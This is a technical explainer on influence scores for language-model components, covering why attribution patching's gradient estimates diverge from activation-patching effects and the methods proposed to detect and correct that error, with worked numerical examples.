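# Influence scores for the internal parts of language models: approximation error and non-unique explanations

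## What is an influence score, and what would an exact one measure?

An influence score is a number that indicates how much an internal part of a neural network matters for something the network outputs. Researchers use these scores in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A large language model has too many parts to study one by one, so researchers typically score them all, keep those with the highest scores and try to work out what they do. The result is often a circuit, a small set of parts and connections proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that errors in the scores carry over into the proposed mechanism.

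It is hard to define what it means for a part of a model to "matter". Most scores in use are low-compute estimates of what would happen if somebody changed the part, which is not quite the same as what the part does when left alone.

### The parts and the output

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this vector as a "residual stream" that the model's units read from and write to. Each layer contains two kinds of unit. Attention heads bring in information from other token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and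 multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the layer's neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after L layers as a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector and Attn_k is the combined output of all the heads in layer k. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

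A component's own term in the sum captures only part of its influence, because every head and MLP takes as its input the sum of everything before it. A head in layer 3 affects the logits through its own term and also through every later term that responds to it. The formula also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters each unit. Barez and colleagues treat the scaling factor as constant for a fixed input. That is reasonable for describing a single run, but altering a term can change the factor.

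Training fixes the model's parameters (or weights), which are the entries of all these matrices, and the model uses the same ones on every input. Activations are the values the model computes with those parameters on one input, so a head can strongly affect the output on one prompt and have little effect on the next. Scoring a component also requires an output metric, a single number whose change is to be explained. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A natural metric for this prompt is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". With the prompt and the rest of the computation held fixed, the metric is a function M(a) of one component's activation a.

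### Ablation, activation patching and attribution patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the change in the metric. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero and gives M(0) − M(a). Mean ablation replaces it with ā, the component's average activation over a dataset, and gives M(ā) − M(a). Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Researchers can also ablate by deleting weights instead of replacing activations.

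The trouble with ablation is that it is blunt. The activations on the Colosseum prompt carry the information that the text is in English, that it concerns a landmark, and that it asks for a location, and ablation may destroy all of this at once. Activation patching is more selective. The investigator runs the model on a contrasting prompt, say "The Louvre is in", and saves the component's activation a′. The investigator then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a with a′, and lets the rest of the model continue from there. Writing d for the difference a′ − a, the measured effect is

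M(a + d) − M(a).

Zero ablation is the special case d = −a. The contrasting prompt determines what the score measures. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would pick out the components that carry information about the prompt's language. A component that behaves identically on both prompts scores zero, however important it is to the model's output. Overwriting a component's activations in the clean run with those from the contrasting run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary. Restoring its clean activations in the contrasting run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants in the literature and little consensus among them, so even a measured effect depends on several choices of method.

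Attribution patching skips the replacement. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating its result from the gradient of the metric, ∇M(a), which gives the rate at which M responds to a very small change in each coordinate of a. The estimate is

∇M(a) · d,

the rate multiplied by the size of the change, summed over coordinates. If M rises by 3 for each unit of a and the patch would raise a by 0.5, the estimate is 1.5. The measured effect minus this estimate is the approximation error.

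People accept the error because activation patching needs a separate run of the model, called a forward pass, for every component and every pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each of which would need its own forward pass to patch. Attribution patching estimates the scores of all components with two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass, because backpropagation computes the derivative of a single number with respect to everything upstream of it at once. Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter. They rank all the components by their estimated scores, then patch the ones at the top. An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but a component with a badly underestimated score may never be patched. Even patching every component individually would not give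 a complete causal account, because components can interact. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, note that a complete account of n components would take 2ⁿ forward passes, one for each subset, which is about a billion for thirty components.

The estimate can also differ from the true score because the two are averaged differently. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true score as the absolute value of its average effect over prompt pairs. Their estimate averages the absolute values instead, so positive and negative effects on different pairs do not cancel. If a component raises the metric by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its true score is 0 and its estimated score is 1, even if the gradient gives the exact effect on every pair.

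Most influence scores are first computed for activations. Researchers then assign each score to the parameters that produced the activation, such as a neuron's row of the first MLP matrix or a head's own matrices. This step is questionable because a parameter is used at every position of every input, while the activation occurred only once. Barez and colleagues treat the question of which training examples influenced an output as a separate subject, called training data attribution.

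### Three gaps

Discussions of whether influence scores are "accurate" tend to run together three questions that have different answers.

An estimate can differ from the measured effect for a purely numerical reason. The gradient describes M at the point a, but M may curve between a and a + d. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) contains a minimal example. A hidden unit y doubles its input, and the output z equals y up to a ceiling of 1. With an input of 1, y is 2 and z is 1. Because z is at its ceiling, its gradient with respect to y is 0, and so is the estimated effect of removing y. Actually removing y changes z from 1 to 0. Researchers can check this kind of estimate by running the intervention.

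A measured effect can also differ from what the component contributes when the model runs normally. Removing a component gives later parts of the network inputs they would not otherwise receive, and some of those parts compensate for the loss (self-repair). The measured effect therefore combines the lost contribution with the network's response to losing it. Measuring more carefully does not help, because the figure is already the correct effect of the removal. The field's terminology obscures this difference. Kramár and colleagues define a component's "contribution" as the size of its intervention effect, and Zhang and Wang call the patching result the "true causal effect". Both usages are harmless in papers about approximation error, where the patching result is the target, but they mislead when a reader takes the same number as a description of the undisturbed model.

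Even a correct contribution may not fully explain a behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway but miss others that serve the same behaviour. For instance, someone who finds an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris may still not know whether that MLP is sufficient or only one of several mechanisms working together. Separately, they discuss how models represent concepts, using the example of refusal, when a chat model declines a request. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but other internal structures may also represent refusal, and the direction may not fully account for it.

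### One small function, several answers

A function with two inputs is enough to show the gaps coming apart. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a small network whose output behaves like

y = min(1, a + b).

Two components have activations a and b, both equal to 1. The baseline, which represents their absence, sets both to 0. The activations sum to 2, but the ceiling limits y to 1. At the baseline, y = 0.

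Since a + b is well above the ceiling, a small change to either input doesn't change y, and both gradients are 0. Setting a to zero gives y = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so removing a alone has no effect, and by symmetry neither does removing b alone. Removing both lowers y from 1 to 0. Starting from the baseline, restoring either input alone raises y from 0 to 1.

Another method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual values. Along the straight path, both inputs equal t, with t running from 0 to 1, and y = min(1, 2t). The gradient with respect to a is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the total change in a, which is 1, gives a score of 0.5. The score for b is the same.

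| Procedure | Calculation | Part of y credited to a |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at a = b = 1, times the change in a | 0 × 1 | 0 |
| Remove a, keep b | min(1, 2) − min(1, 1) | 0 |
| Restore a to the baseline | min(1, 1) − min(1, 0) | 1 |
| Average gradient along the straight path | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Remove a and b together | min(1, 2) − min(1, 0) | 1, for the pair |

The gradient estimate correctly predicts that removing a alone changes nothing. Attribution patching would look perfect here if judged by its agreement with single-component patching. But an engineer who then deleted every component with a score of zero would delete both components and lose the output entirely.

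Each of these numbers exactly measures a different kind of influence. A small change in a would not matter now, the output does not need a while b is present, and a is fully sufficient without b. The 0.5 is the share of the total change assigned to a if the shares must add up to the total and interchangeable parts must get equal amounts. An influence score is therefore exact only relative to an intervention, a baseline and a decision about what the other components are doing during the intervention. Someone who wants to delete a single component safely needs the score for removing it. The score for restoring a component is useful for listing every component capable of producing the behaviour, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend denoising for the same reason in circuits where either of two parts is enough.

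The value 0.5 is an appealing compromise, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defended it formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method, integrated gradients, is the only one that always gives symmetric inputs equal scores among methods that accumulate gradients along a single path from baseline to input. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, observes that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Another rule adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. Its shares also sum to the total and treat symmetric inputs alike. The two rules agree on the function above but not on every function. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole score to x₁, while averaging over orders gives each input one half. Sundararajan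 and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

When scores must add up to the total change in output, a component's score also depends on which other components are active. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes an output that rises by 0.5 when one input is strongly active. When a second, redundant input is active too, the first input's score drops to 0.25, even though the first input hasn't changed.

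Different ways of measuring influence can disagree even when two components are only partly redundant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates exact redundancy with a standard case from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. He concedes that nobody had yet documented exact simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. More often, he writes, several causes of one effect add up, and removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Redundancy is partial when a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the same function. Removing a now lowers y by 0.5, removing b leaves it unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1. The gradient still predicts 0 in all three cases. Integrated gradients assigns 2/3 of the total to a and 1/3 to b, while averaging over orders assigns 3/4 to a and 1/4 to b.

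## Why does a gradient misjudge the effect of a real change?

Attribution patching assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate from a to a + d. This leaves out the second- and higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, which can be significant because patches are usually large.

### The omitted term

For a smooth metric,

M(a + d) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · d + ½ dᵀH d + Φ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at a, and dᵀH d is the curvature in the direction of the patch. Φ is the sum of all terms of third order and above. Subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves the measured effect on the left. The estimate is ∇M(a) · d, so the approximation error is ½ dᵀH d + Φ. Halving the patch halves the estimate but quarters the quadratic term, which is why the method works well for small changes. Zhang and Wang treat the quadratic term as dominant. They bound Φ by a constant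 times the cube of the patch's length, provided the Hessian doesn't change too abruptly along the patch.

The gradient's estimate can be too small or too large, as with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Suppose the metric is M(a) = tanh(a) and a patch moves a from 2 to 0. The metric falls from 0.964 to 0, but the slope at 2 is only 0.071, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.141. If the patch instead moves a from 0 to 2, the slope at the starting point is 1, so the gradient predicts a rise of 2, while the actual rise is 0.964.

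| Patch | Slope at the start | First-order estimate | With the quadratic term | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 0 | 0.071 | −0.141 | −0.414 | −0.964 |
| 0 → 2 | 1 | +2 | +2 | +0.964 |

The same pair of states gives an estimate that is nearly seven times too small or about twice too large, depending on where one takes the gradient. The quadratic term reduces the error in the top row, but not by enough. In the bottom row it has no effect because the curve has no curvature at 0, so Φ accounts for the whole error.

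Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean prompt, while others take it on the contrasting one. In a real model, the two directions also differ because the rest of the network is processing a different prompt in each, so even the measured effects need not be equal and opposite.

For some metrics, the gradient at the unpatched run is zero for every component. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give the example of the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL divergence between a model's patched and unpatched outputs is 0 when there is no patch and can never be negative. The unpatched run is therefore a minimum, where all gradients are zero, so attribution patching gives every component a score of 0 regardless of the patches' actual effects. Syed and colleagues instead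 used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

### Saturated attention

In a transformer, the clearest counterpart to the flat end of tanh is in the attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can read from. The dot product of the query and a key is that position's attention score. A softmax converts the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the positions' value vectors.

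If only one key changes, its position's attention weight follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 as its score changes. For example, if a head reads from two positions with scores 6 and 0, the first has a weight of 0.998. Patching the first key to lower its score to −2 reduces the weight to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at the clean score is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate for this score change of −8 is −0.020, about 45 times too small. If the later layers respond roughly linearly to the attention weight, the estimated effect on the output is too small by the same factor. For the reverse change, from −2 to 6, the gradient estimate is 0.84, which is nearly right only by luck, because the curve steepens after −2 and then flattens again.

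Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Their clean prompt names Barcelona and should lead the model to answer "Spain", and the contrasting prompt does the same with Beijing and China. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large measured effects. Kramár and colleagues call these false negatives, the more serious kind of error when the scores serve as a filter. For many of them, the replacement changed the attention weights a great deal.

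The repair is to stop approximating the softmax. AtP*, the authors' improved version of attribution patching, computes the attention weights that the patched query or key would really produce. It then applies the gradient only to what comes afterwards. With w for the clean weights and w′ for the patched ones, the estimate is

(w′ − w) · ∂M/∂w.

In the example above, −0.878 now replaces −0.020 in the calculation. For queries, the method combines the queries from the contrasting run with the keys from the clean run, which takes about as much compute as the model's ordinary attention computation. For keys, computing a separate softmax for every patched key and every query would take work proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Because changing one score leaves the ratios among the other weights unchanged, the method can adjust the existing weights instead, which reduces the work to the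 square of the prompt length. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

A simpler version of the same trick works for neurons. Overwriting a neuron's value before or after its nonlinear function has the same measured effect, provided the two values correspond. The gradient estimates differ, because an estimate made after the function doesn't have to approximate that function with a straight line. Kramár and colleagues therefore score neurons after the function.

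### Effects that cancel

The gradient adds a component's estimated direct effect on the output to its estimated indirect effects through later layers. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, a modest error in one of them can reduce the total to zero.

Suppose a neuron's direct effect is +1.00 and its indirect effect through one later layer is −0.90, so patching the neuron changes the metric by 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect one by 11 per cent, at −0.999, the estimated total is 0.001. That is a hundredth of the true effect, so the neuron can rank much lower than it should even though the estimate for each path was fairly accurate.

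AtP* handles this with a step called GradDrop. For each layer in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and computes a new estimate for every component. A model with L layers therefore yields L estimates per component. GradDrop adds up their absolute values and divides by L − 1, because dropping a component's own layer always gives zero. If the model in the example has ten layers, dropping the layer that carries the negative effect gives 1.00, dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and the other eight estimates stay at 0.001. The sum is 1.008, and dividing by 9 gives a score of 0.112. This is close to the true 0.10 only because of the numbers chosen, but it is high enough to make the neuron a candidate for patching again, which is GradDrop's only purpose.

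The evidence that cancellation causes such misses is suggestive but incomplete. Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three missed neurons whose scores GradDrop corrected most. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. Two of the neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop can help in that case too, because it breaks up any set of paths that don't all run through the same layers.

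Correcting for cancellation takes L extra backward passes, and the benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for single pairs. For sets of prompts, they recommend only the attention correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They tested how well the methods order components, not how closely the estimated magnitudes match the measured ones, so a good result for AtP* does not justify treating its scores as effect sizes.

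### Attention scores that compensate for one another

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) describes another way in which the softmax produces misleadingly small influence scores. Suppose a head reads from three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first position's attention score moves all the weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second position's score also leaves the output at 1. If both are removed, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

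The gradient for the first score is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The factor outside the parentheses is the first position's weight. Inside, the first term is that position's value times (1 − 0.5), and the second is the sum of the other positions' values times their weights. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient is close to zero whenever the positions with substantial weight contribute similarly to the output.

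But removing either score alone also has an effect of zero, so the gradient has made no approximation error here, and a more accurate estimate of single-component patching would also be zero. The two scores are redundant in the same way as a and b in min(1, a + b), but within a single attention head. AtP* would also give zero, because Kramár and colleagues' formula includes the change in every position's weight, and in this example the changes of −0.5 and +0.5 cancel exactly. This differs from Edin and colleagues' description of AtP* as ignoring the softmax's normalisation.

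Edin and colleagues think that a component that was contributing before the intervention should instead get credit even if another component would have made up for its loss, just as two soldiers who fire fatal shots at the same moment are both responsible for the death. They would give no credit to a component that starts contributing only after the intervention, such as a backup head.

Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies backpropagation in three places. The main change is to recompute the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. With scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same values as before, the third position has a weight of 0.009 and the gradient for the first score is 0.0045. At the temperature they used, 2, the third weight rises to 0.063 and the gradient of the softened softmax is 0.015, about three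 times larger. The third position holds a different value from the first two, so giving it more weight moves the gradient further from zero. If all three values were the same, the gradient would be zero at any temperature.

GIM also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities. Without the halving, each factor in a product such as 3 × 2 = 6 would get a credit of 6, for a total of 12.

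To check that compensation occurs in practice, Edin and colleagues removed a head's two largest attention scores, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the two separate effects added together. They estimated these effects from gradients at the attention weights instead of running the rest of the model, so that later components could not also compensate.

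They then scored input tokens in seven models on six datasets. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring tokens cumulatively and measured the average fall in the output as a fraction of its original value. For Llama-3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, this fraction was 0.18 with the ordinary gradient times the input and 0.69 with GIM. GIM had the best results in most combinations of model and dataset. For internal components, GIM did best in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late ones.

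A test that removes many tokens at once favours scores that credit redundant parts, so these gains don't show that GIM predicts the effects of individual patches better. They also don't show that the temperature works for the reason given, and the authors concede that it alters the gradient in other ways that might explain the improvement. The temperature sometimes made results worse in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the other models, and the authors found no definite explanation.

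### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Researchers had long suspected that it causes errors in attribution patching, and a simplified version that only divides a vector by its length shows why. The metric in this example is the first entry of the result. The vector (4, 0) becomes (1, 0), so the metric is 1. Replacing the vector with (0, 4) gives (0, 1), so the metric falls to 0 and the measured effect is −1. But attribution patching estimates an effect of 0, because the gradient at (4, 0) is zero. Lengthening the vector slightly does not change the result, and turning it slightly changes the first entry only to second order.

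Kramár and colleagues describe Nanda's remedy of treating the denominator as fixed when computing the gradient. Here that gives −4/4 = −1, which is correct because the two vectors have the same length. Nanda expected the problem to be worst for large components such as the whole residual stream, where the clean and patched vectors are likely to have similar lengths but may point in quite different directions.

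Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the suspicion directly by removing the layers. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each replacement. The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals.

The team then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts that name two people and require the model to work out which one receives something. They patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching performs especially badly. As a control, they used a copy given the same amount of retraining with LayerNorm left in. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over token positions and subtracted the LayerNorm-free model's total from the control's.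 The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Removing LayerNorm made no real difference, and the average error was slightly higher without it.

Removing LayerNorm did eliminate the error in direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's direct effect from the final vector while holding the last normalisation factor fixed. The average error was 49 per cent of the average effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero in the LayerNorm-free model, because LayerNorm was the only step being approximated between the component and the logits. A patch in the residual stream must still pass through attention and MLPs, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that the gradient's error probably comes from those. This fits Zhang and Wang's finding that most of the error arises in the network downstream of the patched component. The test covers one small model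 and one task, and retraining may have moved some of the curvature elsewhere, but the result makes LayerNorm unlikely to be the main cause.

### How large the disagreement is

In an early test of attribution patching, Syed and colleagues scored edges (connections between components) in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained little of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, from which they inferred that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

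The slope doesn't establish that. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation, here about 0.52, times the ratio of the two spreads, so the estimates and the measured effects must have varied by about the same amount. A correlation this weak is enough to flatten the fitted line. The evidence is better for the most extreme edges. Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its contrasting value and found that the metric rose quickly and then levelled off, as tanh(a) does when a goes from 0 to 2. A straight line that follows the initial slope therefore overestimates the full change.

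Even so, the method recovered known circuits well. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the highest absolute scores and compared them with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. The method did better on two of three tasks than ACDC, an established method that uses activation patching directly.

The two results are compatible because recovering a circuit only requires its edges to score higher than the rest. Suppose three edges in a circuit have measured effects of 1, 3 and 2 and estimated effects of 10, 1 and 1, while three edges outside it have measured and estimated effects of 0. R² is about 0.01, yet any cut-off between 0 and 1 selects exactly the three circuit edges. The benchmark also used circuits identified by people, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect, so a high benchmark score shows agreement with earlier researchers and is only weak evidence of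 the accuracy of each estimate.

How well estimates and measurements agree can also depend heavily on the model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two systems that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for instance by substituting synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They patched the layers that generate the movements. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5 it was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

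Attribution patching underestimated the effects of most layers in π0.5. When the instruction reversed a direction, attribution patching also got the sign wrong in several layers, estimating effects near zero or slightly positive where patching found clearly negative ones. Excluding these cases raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251 but hardly changed the ordinary correlation, so they explain only part of the failure.

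Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear interactions build up over the layers between the patch and the output, and that reversed directions may push some layers across a threshold or into saturation, but they tested neither idea. The size of the patched components can't be the whole explanation, since both models had entire attention outputs patched and only one showed the problem. The models differ in too many ways for a single comparison to isolate the cause. Still, a researcher who validated attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 and then relied on it in π0.5 would have been badly misled.

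The errors can be quite regular within one model and task. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. Errors on a single prompt tended to have the same sign, and the gradient usually misjudged a given component in a similar way across prompts, so averaging over more prompts leaves much of the error in place.

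## Can the error be detected and corrected?

One way to correct the gradient's error is to sample the slope at many points between a and a + d. Other methods estimate the metric's curvature from second derivatives, rewrite the backward pass, or patch a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to adjust the remaining ones.

### Averaging the gradient along the path

The integrated-gradients score of coordinate i, introduced earlier, is its total change times its average gradient on the straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual values x:

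(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the tanh example from the previous section, the slope rises from 0.071 to 1 as a patch moves a from 2 to 0, and it averages 0.482 over that range. Multiplying this average by the change in a, −2, gives the true effect, −0.964.

When several coordinates change along the path, the output's rate of change is the sum of each coordinate's gradient times its speed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up these rates along the path gives F(x) − F(x′). Each score is one coordinate's part of that total, so the scores must sum to the output difference, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A computer can only sample the path at finitely many points, and they report that this usually takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. If the sum of the computed scores differs much from the output difference, the path needs more points.

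A correct sum doesn't make each score correct, because every path from baseline to input gives the same sum. With min(1, a + b), raising a first and then b gives a score of 1 to a and 0 to b. Raising b first gives the reverse, and the straight path gives 0.5 to each. Removing either component alone has an effect of 0, so no pair of scores that sums to 1 can match both effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points to three further sets of axioms that lead to the straight-path rule. These strengthen the case for dividing the total that way, but they don't make the scores predict the effect of patching a single component.

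For internal components, the path can change one component or all of them. If it changes one activation and holds the rest fixed, the integral equals that component's patching effect exactly. Zhang and Wang calculate that using ten points for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching the same heads directly takes 1,024 forward passes and has no approximation error, so there is little reason to use the one-component path instead. Changing all the components together takes only ten forward and backward passes per prompt, however many components there are, but the resulting scores are shares of the effect of a joint change.

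### Measuring the bend

Zhang and Wang's correction starts from the quadratic term of the error, ½ dᵀH d. For an activation of 1,000 numbers, the Hessian H has a million entries, but the term can be calculated without computing the whole matrix. A first backward pass gives the gradient g. Differentiating the dot product g · d with respect to the activation a then gives the vector H d (a Hessian-vector product, or HVP), and half the dot product of d and H d is the quadratic term. On Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for ordinary attribution patching.

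Dividing the size of the quadratic term by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |dᵀH d| / (2 |∇M · d|).

A score R near 0 suggests that the estimate is stable. When R is near 1, the omitted quadratic term is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. If the higher-order terms Φ are at most a fraction α of the quadratic term, the error relative to the estimate lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R.

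For the tanh patch from 2 to 0, R is 0.272/0.141, or 1.93. This is a clear warning, but it understates the actual error, which is 5.8 times the estimate. For the patch from 0 to 2, R is 0, even though the estimate is about twice the true effect. A low R is therefore reassuring only if Φ is small, and R does not measure Φ.

Zhang and Wang's smoothness condition limits Φ to L‖d‖³/6, where L measures how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. They estimated L by probing the Hessian at three points. The resulting limit held for 82 per cent of the combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Their probes can only underestimate L, so the failures don't contradict the theorem, but they do mean that the calculated limit isn't guaranteed to hold.

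R catches most bad estimates but also raises many false alarms. In a test on 3,600 scores for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the scores. It caught 89 per cent of the estimates with a relative error above 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates had an error that large. This means there were roughly 920 false alarms and 60 misses. That is reasonable for screening, since a false alarm only wastes a little computation.

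### Adding the missing term

The simplest correction adds ½ dᵀH d to the estimate, which leaves Φ as the only error. For the tanh patch from 2 to 0, this changes the estimate from −0.141 to −0.414. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each one. Each step's cubic error shrinks by a factor of K³, and there are K steps, so the bound on the total error shrinks by a factor of K². With two steps, the move from 2 to 1 contributes −0.139 and the move from 1 to 0 contributes −0.740, for a total of −0.879. Five steps give −0.962, and the true change is −0.964.

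A single curvature correction can also make the estimate worse. If a patch moves a from 1 to 5, tanh(a) rises by 0.238, but the gradient at 1 gives an estimate of 1.68. The curvature at 1 is strongly negative, and extending it over a distance of 4 gives a corrected estimate of −3.44, which has the wrong sign and a larger error. Splitting the move into four equal steps and correcting each one gives 0.103.

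Zhang and Wang found both outcomes in real models. The table shows some of their results for attention heads. The error is the average distance between the influence score and the measured effect for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The names task is the two-person task from the previous section. In the year task, the model completes a range such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

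| Task and model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Isolated integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Years, GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
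| Factual recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

On the names task in Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a quadratic approximation, as in the tanh example from 1 to 5. Five steps brought the error back down, but only slightly below the original estimate's.

The factual results are harder to explain. Going from one step to five should cut the upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of 25, but in Gemma-2-2B the error only fell from 43.2 to 40.7 per cent. Isolated integrated gradients, which must converge to the patching effect as the number of points grows, stopped at almost the same figure. Since both methods converge, too few steps probably doesn't explain why they level off at about 41 per cent. The gradients and the patching runs may not have measured quite the same intervention,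 or the metric may change so abruptly somewhere on the path that both methods miss the change. Zhang and Wang treat integrated gradients as the upper limit on accuracy but don't explain why that limit is so low here.

The close agreement between the two right-hand columns is less surprising, because adding the curvature term predicts the gradient halfway along each step, while integrated gradients measures it at points along the path. For the tanh patch from 2 to 0, using just the average of the gradients at 1.5 and 0.5 gives an estimated effect of −0.967. With equal compute, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between the methods on seven of nine tasks, and the multi-step correction was better on the other two.

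### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the curvature that matters lies mostly in the network after the patched component. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own nonlinear function with the curvature of the metric with respect to that neuron's input. Across three models, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent.

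The chain rule shows how the two can be unrelated. If the neuron computes f(z) and the rest of the network turns that into g(f(z)), the second derivative is

g″ · f′² + g′ · f″.

The neuron's own curvature, f″, appears only in the second term. The first can be large even where f is perfectly straight.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to local corrections, though. The one that Zhang and Wang tested uses f″ without the factor g′, which converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the metric. In their results for neurons, however, most of the error from patching before the nonlinear function seems to come from the function itself. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2 per cent when they patched before the function and 4.3 per cent when they patched after it, although the downstream network is the same in both cases. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were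 35.4 and 6.2 per cent. Scoring neurons after the function, as Kramár and colleagues do, takes no extra computation and gives a lower error than the Hessian correction, which only reduced the 35.2 per cent to 11.7.

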